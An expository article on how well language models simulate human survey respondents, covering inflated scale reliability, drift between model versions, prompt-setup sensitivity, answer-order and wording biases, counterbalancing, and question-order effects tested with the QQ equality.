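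This pattern would worry a researcher surveying people. People who score 14 on a nine-question scale reach that total with many different combinations of answers, because each question also measures something the others don't. A respondent who ticks the same column all the way down has probably stopped reading, and researchers include reversed statements partly to catch this. Those statements would not catch a model that reverses its answers to them correctly but still gives each persona one fixed level, and its alpha would remain 1.

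Alpha can therefore be too high, and the right target for a simulation is the value that people produce.

### The 37-model audit

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's August 2026 audit used data from 263 Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 questions about their work performance, engagement and attitudes to change. The questions form 12 short scales. The researchers picked 100 of the employees, gave 37 models the eleven facts about each, and had the models fill in the whole questionnaire in one go. The prompt told the models to use the full scale and not to adjust answers towards what is socially desirable.

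On a typical question, the models' answers varied about half as much as people's, and alpha was higher than the human value in 79% of model-scale pairs. The follow-up covers 47 models and describes the structure in more detail.

| | Median alpha of the 12 scales | Average correlation between questions | Share of variance along the strongest pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 263 people | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
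| Median of 47 models | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| MiniMax M3 | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Gaussian copula fitted to other respondents | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The gap between 0.81 and 0.88 is large enough to affect how many questions a designer keeps. On a six-question scale, an alpha of 0.81 means that the questions correlate at about 0.42 on average, and an alpha of 0.88 means about 0.55. If a designer wants an alpha of at least 0.80 and uses the simulated answers to choose the number of questions, four would appear to be enough, with an alpha of 0.83. With real respondents, those four would reach only about 0.74.

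Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė attribute the high alphas partly to the narrow range of the answers. A narrow range alone can't explain them, because moving every answer halfway towards the average leaves alpha unchanged. Alpha rises when the variation specific to single questions shrinks proportionally more than the variation all questions share. A rough estimate from the medians puts the shared variance in the models' answers at about 39% of the human level and the question-specific variance at about 22%. So simulated employees differ less from one another than real ones do, and each one also answers more uniformly from question to question. The exception is gpt-5.4-mini, whose alphas were too low.

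Overly coherent answers can also produce relationships that do not appear in people's answers. The audit tested seven chains of the form "A affects B, which affects C" that had no detectable effect among the real employees. Four were statistically significant in the models' pooled answers. Even in the answers from gpt-5.4-mini, which had low alphas, attitudes and performance correlated at 0.75, twice the human correlation of 0.37.

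The audit's main measure is a Psychometric Similarity Score from 0 to 1. It combines the simulated sample's match to the human data on distributions (25%), correlations (25%), the alpha of one scale (20%), one chain of effects from attitudes through engagement to performance (20%) and differences between groups (10%). The best model, MiniMax M3, scored 0.81. The Gaussian copula, a statistical method that beat language models in Kumagae and Kaneko's test, scored 0.82 when fitted to the other 163 employees. The real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.89.

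These three numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. The 100 people were among the 263 they were scored against, which raises their scores. In the follow-up, the researchers scored everything against the 100 alone and added a second sample of 100 real employees. The second sample averaged 0.79, and eight models did better, the best reaching 0.84. The chain of effects and the group differences vary so much between two small groups of real people that a model can outscore people by luck. A sample of 100 is large enough to compare the distribution of answers, and there the second sample scored 0.99 and no model exceeded 0.90.

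Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also ran a test that does not depend on the score, training a classifier to tell simulated respondents from real ones. Given one of each, it would correctly pick the simulated one about 99% of the time for the median model and at least 97% of the time for every model. It could not tell the copula's respondents from real ones.

### Running the study on a newer model

When a pollster repeats a survey with the same questions, differences in the results come from changes in the public or from sampling error. In a simulated survey, they may also arise because the provider has replaced the model between rounds.

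The best-known early example is Bisbee and colleagues' *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*. They had ChatGPT 3.5 simulate 7,530 participants in the American National Election Studies, 30 times each, and rate social and political groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The averages were close to the human ones, but the answers varied too little. For a study of whether hostility between party supporters had grown since 2012, the required sample calculated from the simulated data was 16 people, compared with 129 from the real data. When personal characteristics were used to predict the ratings, 48% of the coefficients differed significantly from the human ones, and about a third of those had the opposite sign. *Are Large Language Models Chameleons?* (2024) also found good averages but too little variation with GPT-3.5 on European data, including one case with almost no variation among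 women.

Bisbee and colleagues also ran a simpler prompt in April, June and July 2023. OpenAI updated the model on 25 June. On the fitted line, a group rated 20 in April was rated about 23 in June and about 34 in July, while ratings of 80 hardly changed. The prompt placed every persona in the year 2019, so changes in public opinion between runs cannot explain the difference. OpenAI kept the old version available only until September 2023.

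Newer evidence on model changes is no more reassuring than the evidence from ChatGPT 3.5, which is long obsolete. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's follow-up, from October 2026, compares the newest release in ten product lines with the release in their original audit. Eight scored lower, five of them by more than sampling noise, and none improved by more than noise. Some of these drops are not robust. Almost all of Claude Opus's drop, from 0.74 (version 4.8) to 0.61 (version 5.5), came from the chain of effects. The drop from 0.61 for GPT-5.5 to 0.51 for GPT-6.1 Sol, which ranked last of 47, did not depend on that chain.

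The five-point gain that Park and colleagues measured with the same GPT-6.1 Sol can also be real, because they counted matching answers from agents built on interviews, whereas the audit used eleven facts and looked at how answers fit together across a sample. The newer models in the audit also used a narrower part of the scale than the older ones. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest that training assistants to give moderate answers may be responsible, but they did not test this.

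Sometimes nobody can repeat a study because the model is no longer available. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), which concerns a different use of language models, reports that four of its eight model endpoints were gone within ten weeks. Researchers can avoid this problem by downloading an open-weight model and keeping the file. The best open-weight models trail the best commercial ones by some months, but this seems a small drawback if others can check the study.

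### Researchers' choices

Two researchers using the same model can get different results if they set up the simulation differently. Cummins simulated 85 real participants who had answered two scales, one on whether people get what they deserve and one on gut feelings about Black and White Americans. He tested 252 combinations of model, temperature or reasoning effort, persona detail and number of questions per prompt.

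In the human data the two scales correlated at 0.26. The simulated correlations ran from −0.40 to 0.78. With 85 respondents, chance alone should keep nearly all of them within about 0.3 of their average of 0.21, so the choice of setup clearly mattered. The setup closest to the human result, at 0.24, used GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 gave 0.00 and raising it to 1.5 gave −0.18, and nobody could have known beforehand that 1 would come closest.

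The human benchmark is also noisy. When Cummins repeatedly split the 85 people into halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, while the simulated correlations differed from the human ones by 0.26. This noise is a fair defence of the simulations in his first study. It doesn't help much with his second, where he reran the third study by Argyle and colleagues with 66 setups and the match between human and simulated associations ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

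Trying many prompts and keeping the best is risky, because a prompt can improve one measure and worsen another. Huang and Lee found that, in all three models, putting the person's party first in a prompt written like a formal survey record improved agreement with individuals' answers about federal oversight of vaccines, though one of the gains could have been chance. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, formal prompts on average raised agreement on that question but made the overall distribution of answers worse. When Bisbee and colleagues changed "You are" to "I am" in the persona, the simulated public became less polarised, which was more realistic, but the average error rose.

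Surveys of people also involve choices, such as wording and weighting, but a researcher can try 252 simulations in an afternoon and may report only one.

### What would settle the dispute

Most models answer consistently enough that one run gives nearly the same averages as ten, so noise is a weak objection to replacing people with simulated respondents. Critics can point out that the models are consistent even where people's answers vary, and that a software update changed the opinions of simulated respondents who were supposed to be living in 2019. Those who favour limited use can conclude that corrections should be estimated again for each model version, and that the prompt should be fixed before looking at the human answers, or chosen using one half of them and tested on the other.

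*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) goes part of the way towards a decisive test. It correlates personas' answers when a question is repeated or reworded, and compares the results with correlations for real people whom the General Social Survey interviewed two years apart. But that panel dates from 2006 to 2008, the personas come from 2024, and some people will have changed their minds between interviews.

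A better test would have one group of people answer a new questionnaire twice within a few weeks, with some questions reworded the second time and some scales containing reversed statements. Researchers would fix the prompts beforehand, run the same design on simulated versions of those people, and rerun it when the next model comes out. Critics would have to drop this part of their argument if the simulated answers varied about as much as the people's did, had similar alphas, and changed no more after the model update than a second sample of people would differ from the first. On present evidence, most models would pass this test on repeated averages and fail it on alpha.

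## Answer order, labels and question wording

People's answers also depend on the order of the options and the wording of the question, so a simulated respondent that reacts to both may be imitating people well. Survey researchers have studied these effects since the 1940s by randomly assigning respondents to different versions of the same question. Their results show the size and direction of the effects that simulated respondents should reproduce.

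### How format changes people's answers

In 1984 the General Social Survey asked Americans to choose the three most desirable qualities in a child from a card listing 13. About two thirds saw the list in its standard order and the rest saw it reversed. Krosnick and Alwin (1987) report in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement* that 26.4% chose good manners when it was first on the list and 10.1% when it was last. For honesty, the figures were 65.7% when it was third and 48.4% when it was eleventh. For consideration for others, they were 39.5% when it was third and 24.9% when it was eleventh. The percentages for qualities near the middle of the list barely changed.

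Krosnick and Alwin argue that readers favor the first few options because they think hardest about them, look for reasons to choose them, and often settle for an answer that is good enough. This tendency was stronger among people with less schooling and smaller vocabularies.

When an interviewer reads the options aloud, the last one has the advantage, because each new option cuts short the listener's thinking about the one before. Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007), in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, pooled 548 experiments on two-option questions from Gallup's telephone polls. An option gained 2.19 percentage points on average from coming last. The last option had a statistically significant advantage in 19.2% of the experiments, and the first option in 1.8%.

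A typical experiment, with about 850 people, is too small to detect a two-point shift reliably. If the effect had been 2.19 points on every question, roughly 9% of the experiments would have shown a significant gain for the last option. Twice that share did, so some questions must have had much larger effects. Holbrook and colleagues found the largest effects on questions that were hard to follow, especially among the least educated, and on questions that came late in the interview.

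Wording can matter more than order. In an experiment Donald Rugg reported in 1941, 62% of people said no when asked whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, but only 46% said yes when asked whether it should forbid them. The two answers are logically equivalent, but "forbid" sounds harsher.

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran many experiments on question wording for *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). In one, about 60% of people agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, while about 57% of a matching sample agreed with the opposite statement. At least 17% of the public would therefore apparently agree with either. Schuman and Presser also found that many people with no opinion will give one if they seem to be expected to. About 30% offered a view on an obscure farm trade bill, but only about 10% did when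 interviewers made it easy to say they had no opinion.

### Preferring the letter A

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) provided early evidence that a model's answer can depend more on the answer format than on the question. The researchers put 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They used no personas and read the answers from the probabilities of the answer letters.

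Real answers to census questions differ greatly in how evenly they split. For example, men and women are about equally numerous, but very few people have given birth in the past year. Each model, however, split its answers about as evenly on one question as on another.

The researchers traced this to what they call A-bias, the share of answers that go to the option labelled "A", averaged over all orders of the options, minus the share expected by chance. Their example is a question about whether "this person" has given birth in the past 12 months. With "Yes" as option A, the model gives A a probability of 0.82 and B 0.11, or 88% yes when the two are rescaled to sum to 100%. With "No" as option A, it gives A 0.80 and B 0.15, or 84% no. All the models had a substantial A-bias. It was as strong after instruction tuning as before, and the smallest models picked "A" almost regardless of the question.

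Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also shuffled the letters, so that "B. Male" might come before "A. Female", to separate the effect of the letter from that of the position. Both mattered for most questions, but the letter usually mattered more. They suspected this was because "A" often begins English sentences. When they replaced "B" with "I", which begins sentences even more often, small models switched to "I". When they used letters that are about equally common, the letters mattered somewhat less but the position mattered more.

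*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for cultural values, describes an unresolved dispute over whether models' bias toward certain answers comes from the answers' letters or their positions. In one experiment it cites, removing the option letters from exam questions cut a measure of the bias from 5.5 to 1.0 for GPT-3.5, but only from 28.7 to 13.7 for the smaller Falcon model. Other researchers it cites found that position had a strong effect.

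Kandlinger, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?*, gave eight open-weight models 1,235 opinion questions with the options in six different orders. Removing the letter labels from the options also made the instruction-tuned models answer more consistently.

### How counterbalancing works

The standard remedy for order effects is counterbalancing, which means asking in every order and averaging the results. Suppose a model asked to agree or disagree with a statement picks the first option 70% of the time. It will agree 70% of the time when "agree" comes first and 30% of the time when "disagree" does. A researcher who tried only one order would report a clear majority for or against the statement, depending on the order. The average across both orders is 50%, which correctly shows that the model has no leaning.

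Suppose a second model agrees 80% of the time when "agree" comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second. It also picks the first option 70% of the time on average, since 80% and 60% average to 70%. But its average agreement is 60%, so it leans toward agreeing. In both models, half the gap between the two orders, 20 points, measures the effect of being listed first.

An average of 50% is still ambiguous, because it could come from a public split evenly between firm supporters and firm opponents, or from simulated respondents that favor whichever option comes first. Researchers can tell these apart by asking each respondent the question in both orders. Firm supporters and opponents give the same answer both times, whereas a simulated respondent that picks the first option 70% of the time does so with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%, less than the 50% expected from random answers.

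Averaging the two orders also pulls any opinion the model does express toward 50%. Suppose half of a model's answers simply take the first option, and the other half express an opinion, which is "agree" 80% of the time. The model then answers "agree" 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90% of the time when that option comes first and 40% when it comes second, for an average of 65%. If the researcher knew that the answers were this kind of mixture, the 50-point gap would equal the share that follows position, and (65% − 25%) / 0.5 would recover the 80%. But nobody knows whether a model works this way, and the correction becomes very unstable as the share that follows position approaches 100%.

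When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues asked models census questions and averaged over the order of the answer options, the answers of models without instruction tuning were close to an even split across the options on nearly every question. The answers of instruction-tuned models varied more from question to question but were not consistently closer to the census. GPT-4's answers were the most similar to people's, but they were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

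This result undermines some claims about whose opinions models express. A model whose answers are split almost evenly will look most like whichever group has the most evenly spread answers. Santurkar and colleagues found in 2023 that models without instruction tuning were closest to moderates, people with lower incomes, and Protestants or Catholics. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that these groups had the most evenly spread answers among the ideological, income and religious groups in those surveys.

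Supporters of simulated respondents can object that a model without a persona has no particular person to answer as. An even split between answers is not an absurd guess about someone whose age and sex the model does not know, though it is a poor one for a question about giving birth. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also had models fill in whole questionnaires one answer at a time, with earlier answers in view, using the 2016 election questions and the interview-style prompt of Argyle and colleagues. A classifier could tell these simulated respondents from real ones at least 99% of the time. This experiment did not start from real people's profiles, as the one by Argyle and colleagues did, so it tests what the models generate unaided.

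### Edits that people ignore

Researchers can also check whether a model reacts to the same changes in a question as people do. Tjuatja and colleagues wrote pairs of questions that differed by a single edit. Some edits were of five kinds known to shift people's answers: reversing the options, replacing "allow" with "forbid", turning a question into a statement to agree with, adding or removing a "don't know" option, and adding or removing a middle option. Others were typos, such as two swapped letters. A humanlike respondent would change its answers in the expected direction after the first five kinds of edit and keep them the same after typos. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite this work as consistent with their own.

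The models generally did not react to edits in the questions as people do. The chat versions of Llama 2 reacted less than the original versions to edits that change people's answers, and more to typos. People tend to be easier to sway when they are unsure of their opinion, but the models were not easier to sway when their original answers were more uncertain. Models that matched the distribution of human opinions were also no more likely to react to edits as people do.

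Those models are long out of date. In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) put World Values Survey questions to nine somewhat newer models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They applied ten edits, ran about 167,000 simulated interviews, and counted how often an edit left the distribution of answers exactly the same. They used no personas either.

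Paraphrasing a question changed most models' answers more than replacing single words with synonyms did. Wrong characters had a larger effect than swapped letters, perhaps because swapped letters are a common typing mistake and appear often in the training text. Answers were also less stable on ten-point scales than on four-point ones. For nearly every model, combining a paraphrase with reversed answer options changed answers the most. Another model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote the paraphrases, and some may have changed the meaning slightly, in which case a different answer would be reasonable.

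The effects of "don't know" and middle options depended on the model. Removing the "don't know" option had little effect on the larger models, but it moved some small models' answers towards the middle of the scale. Adding a middle option drew the larger models' answers towards it.

Kandlinger and colleagues tested five alternative wordings of the answer scale for each of their questions. Models without instruction tuning sometimes reversed their position when the scale changed. Instruction tuning cut the variation by about half. The older result that chat models reacted more to typos may be compatible with this, because instruction tuning could make a model better at recognising equivalent scales without making it robust to misspellings.

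Sensitivity to wording is a particular problem when comparing two simulated surveys. Suppose a company shows each of two advertisements to 10,000 simulated respondents, using a differently worded prompt for each advertisement, and finds that 52% like the first and 50% like the second. The standard error of the difference is about 0.7 points, so the result looks highly significant. But if rewording a prompt without changing its meaning typically moves the result by 3 points, the difference has an additional standard error of √2 × 3, or about 4.2 points, and the two-point gap could easily come from wording alone. Simulating a million respondents would not reduce this additional error, but averaging over 20 wordings of each prompt would cut it to about 0.9 points.

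This assumes that the wording affects each advertisement's results independently, but using the same prompt for both can cancel part of the error. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) argues more generally that simulated respondents' answers vary systematically across equivalent prompts, and proposes a statistical test that accounts for this variation.

### The direction of the bias in newer models

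Rupprecht and colleagues found that all nine of their models favoured the last option, although they had expected the models to favour the first, as people reading a list do. Llama 3.1 8B chose an option more than 20 times as often when the researchers moved it from first place to last.

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found an answer-order effect even when the model was given personas. Reversing the answer scale for a random half of the simulated answers moved the average by about 0.20 on a normalised scale, and every subgroup shifted towards options later in the list. The model, Phi-3-mini, was very small, which may explain the size of the effect. Order effects can be serious for latent states, where the average matters most. In *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026), reversing the options changed the sign of one model's age gap.

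Larger recent models are often less sensitive to answer order. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) checks for order effects while studying whether models give in when a user pushes back. Options gained only 2.1 points from being listed first, about the size of the average effect in Gallup's experiments, though in the opposite direction. For 82.7% of question-model pairs, the answer was the same in all 33 attempts, some of which reordered the options. But in follow-up questions, GPT-5-mini shifted by up to 23.3 points towards the last option when it had to answer yes or no, and by 15.8 points towards the first when it restated its answer freely.

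The direction of the order effect therefore varies even within one model, so researchers cannot measure it once and subtract it from later results. Haonan Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, found the same in a much larger test of 1.35 million trials on ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models. On yes-or-no questions, the Gemini models leaned towards the first option, and every Claude model with a sizable effect leaned towards the last. When the answers had other labels, the same model could lean the opposite way.

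The test used moral dilemmas rather than survey questions, and the models answered without personas, but it separates causes that most order experiments mix together. Suppose a model answers yes 30% of the time when asked whether it approves of a decision, and yes 20% of the time when asked in a separate prompt whether it opposes it. The first result implies 30% support for the decision, and the second implies 80%, because the model said 80% of the time that it did not oppose it. The average is 55%, but the 50-point gap could come from a bias towards the word "no", towards the position where "no" appears, or towards rejecting whatever the question proposes.

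Huang asks both questions with "yes" first and again with "no" first to isolate the effect of position. To separate the effect of the word from that of the answer it expresses, Huang also replaces "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as "A" and "B" and varies which label goes with which answer. Any remaining preference for affirming what the question proposes cannot be due to a word, a letter or a position.

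| | Gap in yes-or-no questions | Part due to position | Part due to the word | Pull towards affirming, with A and B as labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning off | −0.91 | −0.21 | −0.70 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.33 | −0.40 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, reasoning off | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.03 | +0.42 |

The scale runs from −1 to +1, where negative numbers are pulls towards "no" or the last position and positive numbers are pulls towards "yes", the first position or affirming. The Claude models' large biases come almost entirely from the answer word and its position, so proper counterbalancing would remove them. GPT-5.6-Luna appears unbiased on yes-or-no questions, but with neutral labels it tends to affirm whatever the question proposes. If it had no leaning on a dilemma, a pull of 0.42 towards affirming would mean that it supported an action 71% of the time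 when asked about supporting it and 29% of the time when asked about opposing it. This tendency probably did not show up in the yes-or-no format because the model was also drawn away from the word "yes", and the two pulls cancelled.

People also tend to agree with survey statements, which allows a rough comparison. On Schuman and Presser's question about crime, about 60% of respondents blamed individuals when that meant agreeing with the statement, and 43% did when it meant disagreeing. The difference is 0.17 on Huang's scale, well below GPT-5.6-Luna's 0.42. The typical human figure may be lower, because the tendency was unusually easy to see on this question. However, Huang's estimates rest on only 18 dilemmas, and the interval for GPT-5.6-Luna runs from 0.27 to 0.58.

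### Does counterbalancing repair the data or hide the fault?

For the average answer to a two-option question, counterbalancing the order works well if the order effect is small. A two-point gap between orders does almost no harm once it is averaged out, and pollsters randomise the order for people for the same reason. If the gap is 40 points, averaging still removes the position effect, but most of what went into the average had nothing to do with the question. Readers can't tell which case applies if the researcher publishes only the average.

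Averaging also leaves in any bias from features of the question that the researcher did not vary. If a simulated poll asks whether people agree with a statement and presents the options in both orders, the average is still biased towards agreement. To remove that bias, the researcher must also ask about the opposite statement, as questionnaires with reversed statements do.

Order effects are harder to correct on scales with more than two points. Five options can be arranged in 120 orders, and scrambling an agree-disagree scale makes it hard to read, so researchers usually just reverse it. The middle option stays in the middle both times, so any pull towards it remains. Averaging the two orders splits a pull towards the last option between the two ends of the scale. Suppose the model's answers on a five-point scale would otherwise be 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%, but 30% of the time it picks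 the last option regardless. One order gives 7%, 14%, 28%, 14% and 37%, and the other gives the mirror image. Averaging the two gives 22%, 14%, 28%, 14% and 22%. The mean answer is correct, but the share at the extremes has risen from 20% to 44%, which makes opinion look more polarised than it is.

Randomising the answer order once for each simulated respondent is the version of this remedy that needs the fewest model calls, but it adds noise to individual answers. The noise lowers the correlation between simulated and human answers, which reduces the savings from using interviews to correct the simulated answers. Asking each simulated respondent in both orders and averaging the two answers takes twice as many model calls but avoids much of this noise. It also lets the researcher report how often the two answers match.

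*GYROval* concludes that changing the answer order is the only workable remedy for models accessed through a company's service that returns only text. Huang's alternative is to list no options. The models stated their decisions in their own words, and a second model classified them. Two families of classifying models agreed on 99.3% of the decisions that both scored, and the results had a median correlation of 0.87 with those from detailed rating scales. Maier and colleagues used a similar method for purchase intentions but matched the text to reference sentences. Free text removes the listed options, but the choice of classifier or reference sentences can then affect the result.

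In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh (2026) set up 2,592 combinations of model, persona, framing, tone of instructions, temperature and number of worked examples, and argue that researchers usually do not disclose these choices. Adding two answer orders and four ways of labelling the options would raise the total to 20,736. Researchers do not need to run them all, but if they report a simulated poll from one combination, they should at least also report the result with the options reversed.

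### Should a good simulation reproduce human order effects?

When the goal is to estimate public opinion, the human order effect is an error that a simulation has no reason to imitate. But the human benchmark contains this error whenever the original survey used a fixed order. In the 1984 experiment, a simulated estimate of 18% for good manners would have almost exactly matched the average of the two orders, but would have been about 8 points too low against the standard card alone. A fair comparison therefore has to give the model the same order as the human survey, or use a human survey that randomised the order. It also matters whether people read or heard the options, because the direction of the human effect depends on this and a model does neither in quite the human sense.

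A model used to test a questionnaire before it goes to people should reproduce human order and wording effects, because the test is meant to find them. A designer in 1940, for example, would have wanted to know that "forbid" gets 16 points less support than "not allow". Tjuatja and colleagues found that a model that matches the public's opinions may not react to wording as people do, so a designer needs separate evidence that it does.

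Simulations also need to reproduce which respondents are affected by the order of the options, not just the size of the effect. In people, order effects come from limited attention and are larger among those with less schooling, so simulated respondents with less education should be more sensitive to order. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, however, the effect seemed to come from the underlying model rather than from the persona. If that holds for larger models, reversing the options in a simulated pretest will show how the model handles lists, but not which respondents will stop reading after the first few options.

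## Question order and the memory of earlier answers

People's answers to a question can also depend on the questions they have just answered. In September 1997 Gallup asked half of a sample whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and then asked the same about his vice president, Al Gore. The other half heard about Gore first. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, gives the results:

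| Rated honest and trustworthy | Asked first | Asked second |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 50% | 57% |
| Gore | 68% | 60% |

Gore led by 18 points when each man was rated first and by 3 points when each was rated second. Each man's rating moved towards the other's when it came second, presumably because people still had their first judgement in mind.

A question can also affect the answers to a broader one that follows it. In a December 2008 poll cited in *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory*, 78% of people said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, compared with 88% when the interviewer had just asked about George W. Bush's performance as president. Both cases fit Zaller and Feldman's account of survey answers, in which an earlier question changes which considerations come to mind.

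### The QQ equality

One number in the Clinton–Gore poll hardly moved. The share of people who gave the two men different answers, calling one honest and the other not, was 0.221 in one order and 0.225 in the other. Write p_CG(yes, no) for the share of the Clinton-first group who said yes to Clinton and then no to Gore, and p_GC(yes, no) for the share of the Gore-first group who said yes to Gore and then no to Clinton. The difference between the two orders is

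q = [p_CG(yes, no) + p_CG(no, yes)] − [p_GC(yes, no) + p_GC(no, yes)]

The QQ equality (short for "quantum question") states that q = 0. Nothing in probability theory requires this, because the two orders go to different people. One poll is weak evidence for the equality. If 1,000 people are split into two groups, chance alone typically produces a gap of two or three points in a share of this size, so a gap of 0.4 points is partly luck. Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014) provide stronger evidence in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*. They found that the equality held closely across 72 datasets (70 national surveys of 651 to 3,006 people each and two laboratory experiments).

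Wang and Busemeyer (2013) had used the mathematics of quantum theory to predict that the share of people who say yes to one question and no to the other would be the same in both orders. The simplest version of their model represents a person's state of mind as an arrow, and each question as a "yes" axis and a "no" axis at right angles. Answering a question turns the arrow onto the axis of the chosen answer. The chance that the next answer differs is then sin²θ, where θ is the angle between the two questions' "yes" axes. This angle is the same whether the Clinton or the Gore question comes first, so the share of differing answers is too.

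This simplest version doesn't fit the poll it is meant to explain. If half the people call Clinton honest and 22% of each half then give Gore the opposite answer, Gore's rating should be 0.5 × 78% + 0.5 × 22% = 50%, but it was 60%. *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* (2015) makes the general point that data can satisfy the QQ equality and still fail a stricter test that the simplest quantum models must pass. More elaborate quantum models can still be consistent with such data.

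An ordinary explanation also produces the equality. Suppose people repeat their previous answer with probability r and otherwise answer as if the question had come first. With r = 0.4, Gore's rating in second place is 68 + 0.4 × (50 − 68) = 60.8% and Clinton's is 50 + 0.4 × (68 − 50) = 57.2%, both within a point of the poll. The share of people giving different answers to the two questions is 0.6 × (0.5 × 0.32 + 0.5 × 0.68) = 0.30 in both orders, so q is exactly 0, although that share is too high. Kang proves that this kind of repetition always satisfies the equality. But it explains people's answers poorly across the 72 datasets. It predicts bigger shifts where the two questions' first-place ratings are further apart, and the correlation between the size of the shift and that gap was only 0.04.

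The equality should hold only if nothing but the preceding question changes the context. The known exception is a poll about the baseball players Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson. *Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (2015) explains that interviewers in that poll also gave people background information.

### A choice that human surveys do not offer

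Pollsters cannot stop people from remembering the previous question, so they randomise the order and average the results. In one Pew Research Center poll about reducing the deficit, the order affected the answers, but protecting Social Security and Medicare came out ahead whether people heard it first, second or third.

With simulated respondents, the researcher decides whether order effects can happen. If each question goes into a separate prompt, Gore's simulated rating is the same in both orders, apart from sampling noise, so a study in this format cannot reproduce the 1997 result however good the model is.

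When a model answers questions in a running conversation, their order can affect its answers. If it is given the whole battery at once, it has every question before it answers the first, unlike a respondent in an interview. Question 30 can then influence the answer to question 1, and the model may recognise a well-known questionnaire from its items.

A conversation also preserves earlier answers word for word, unlike human memory. Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, asked 325 people about one issue, then another, then the first again, using 12 sets of issues. Their theory predicts that people will repeat an answer if asked again immediately but may change it after answering a question about something else, and the results supported this. A model that still has its first answer in the prompt can copy it when the question is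 repeated.

### Why near-certain answers spoil the test

Kang tested the QQ equality on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open-weight model, with 18 pairs of questions. Ten came from historical surveys, three were copies of such pairs with different names, and five were new. For each pair, Kang asked the first question and read the probabilities of the two answers. Kang then wrote each possible answer into the conversation as if the model had given it, asked the second question and read the probabilities again. For example, if the first answer is yes with probability 0.7, and the second is yes with probability 0.8 after a yes and 0.3 after a no, the two answers differ with probability 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.23. Repeating these steps with the questions in the other order gives the second half of q.

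The model did not produce probabilities like these, which the method needs. For 17 of the 18 pairs, most of the measured answers had a probability above 0.99. For the eight pairs from surveys with a known year, Kang also told the model to answer as a respondent in that year, but the answers to seven of them were still near-certain.

When every answer is certain, each order produces a single combination of answers. The share of differing answers is then 0 or 1, never a value in between like the 0.22 in the Clinton–Gore poll, and q can only be 0, 1 or −1. In one of Kang's pairs, the probability of yes to both questions was 39% in one order and zero in the other. The order moved both answers by 39 points, but the equality held exactly because the two answers never differed in either order.

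That 39% was an average over two ways of labelling the options. Swapping which option was "A" changed whether the equality held for 4 of the 13 pairs that used letters. For one pair, q was −0.56 with one labelling and +0.92 with the other, which average to only +0.18. Overall, 13 pairs violated the equality and 5 satisfied it, but Kang rightly draws no conclusions about how the model forms its answers.

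The problem affects any study that treats a model's next-token probabilities as the spread of opinion in a group. Sampling does not help, because if one answer has a 99% probability, a hundred samples will include only about one different answer. Kang recommends checking for near-certain answers before interpreting the results. Kang tested only one small model, but the problem is probably common. Armstrong (2026) studied 19 instruction-tuned models in *Written Once, Read Differently*. In about two thirds of the question pairs, the model gave one answer at least 99% probability when the second question was asked alone.

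Using many personas is a better remedy. A thousand simulated respondents can split 60–40 even if each is certain of its answer, and the order effect then appears in the respondents whose answers change with the question order. However, if half the personas violate the equality in one direction and half in the other, the violations cancel in the pooled result, so Kang advises reporting results for the components as well as the total.

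### What an earlier answer does to the next one

Armstrong isolated the effect of the earlier answer itself, using 22 open-weight models and six yes-or-no questions on each of 120 subjects, such as chess. The models had to answer as a randomly selected adult taking a short opinion survey. Armstrong wrote either "Yes" or "No" into the conversation as the model's first answer, keeping everything else the same, then asked a different question about the same subject and compared the results.

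Whether the earlier answer was yes or no usually affected the next answer, but the direction of the effect depended on the model. In the smallest Qwen3 model, an earlier yes made a second yes more likely for every pair of questions. In Llama 3.1 8B it did so for 19% of pairs, and in Gemma 2 9B for 56%. The average change in the probability of "yes" was between 6 and 22 percentage points in every model except the smallest Qwen3, where it was 71.

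In the model Kang audited, answering yes to one question made a yes to a later question more likely for 12% of question pairs under the survey prompt and for 81% under a prompt describing a helpful assistant. A researcher pretesting a questionnaire on that model could therefore reverse most of the order effects by rewriting one instruction.

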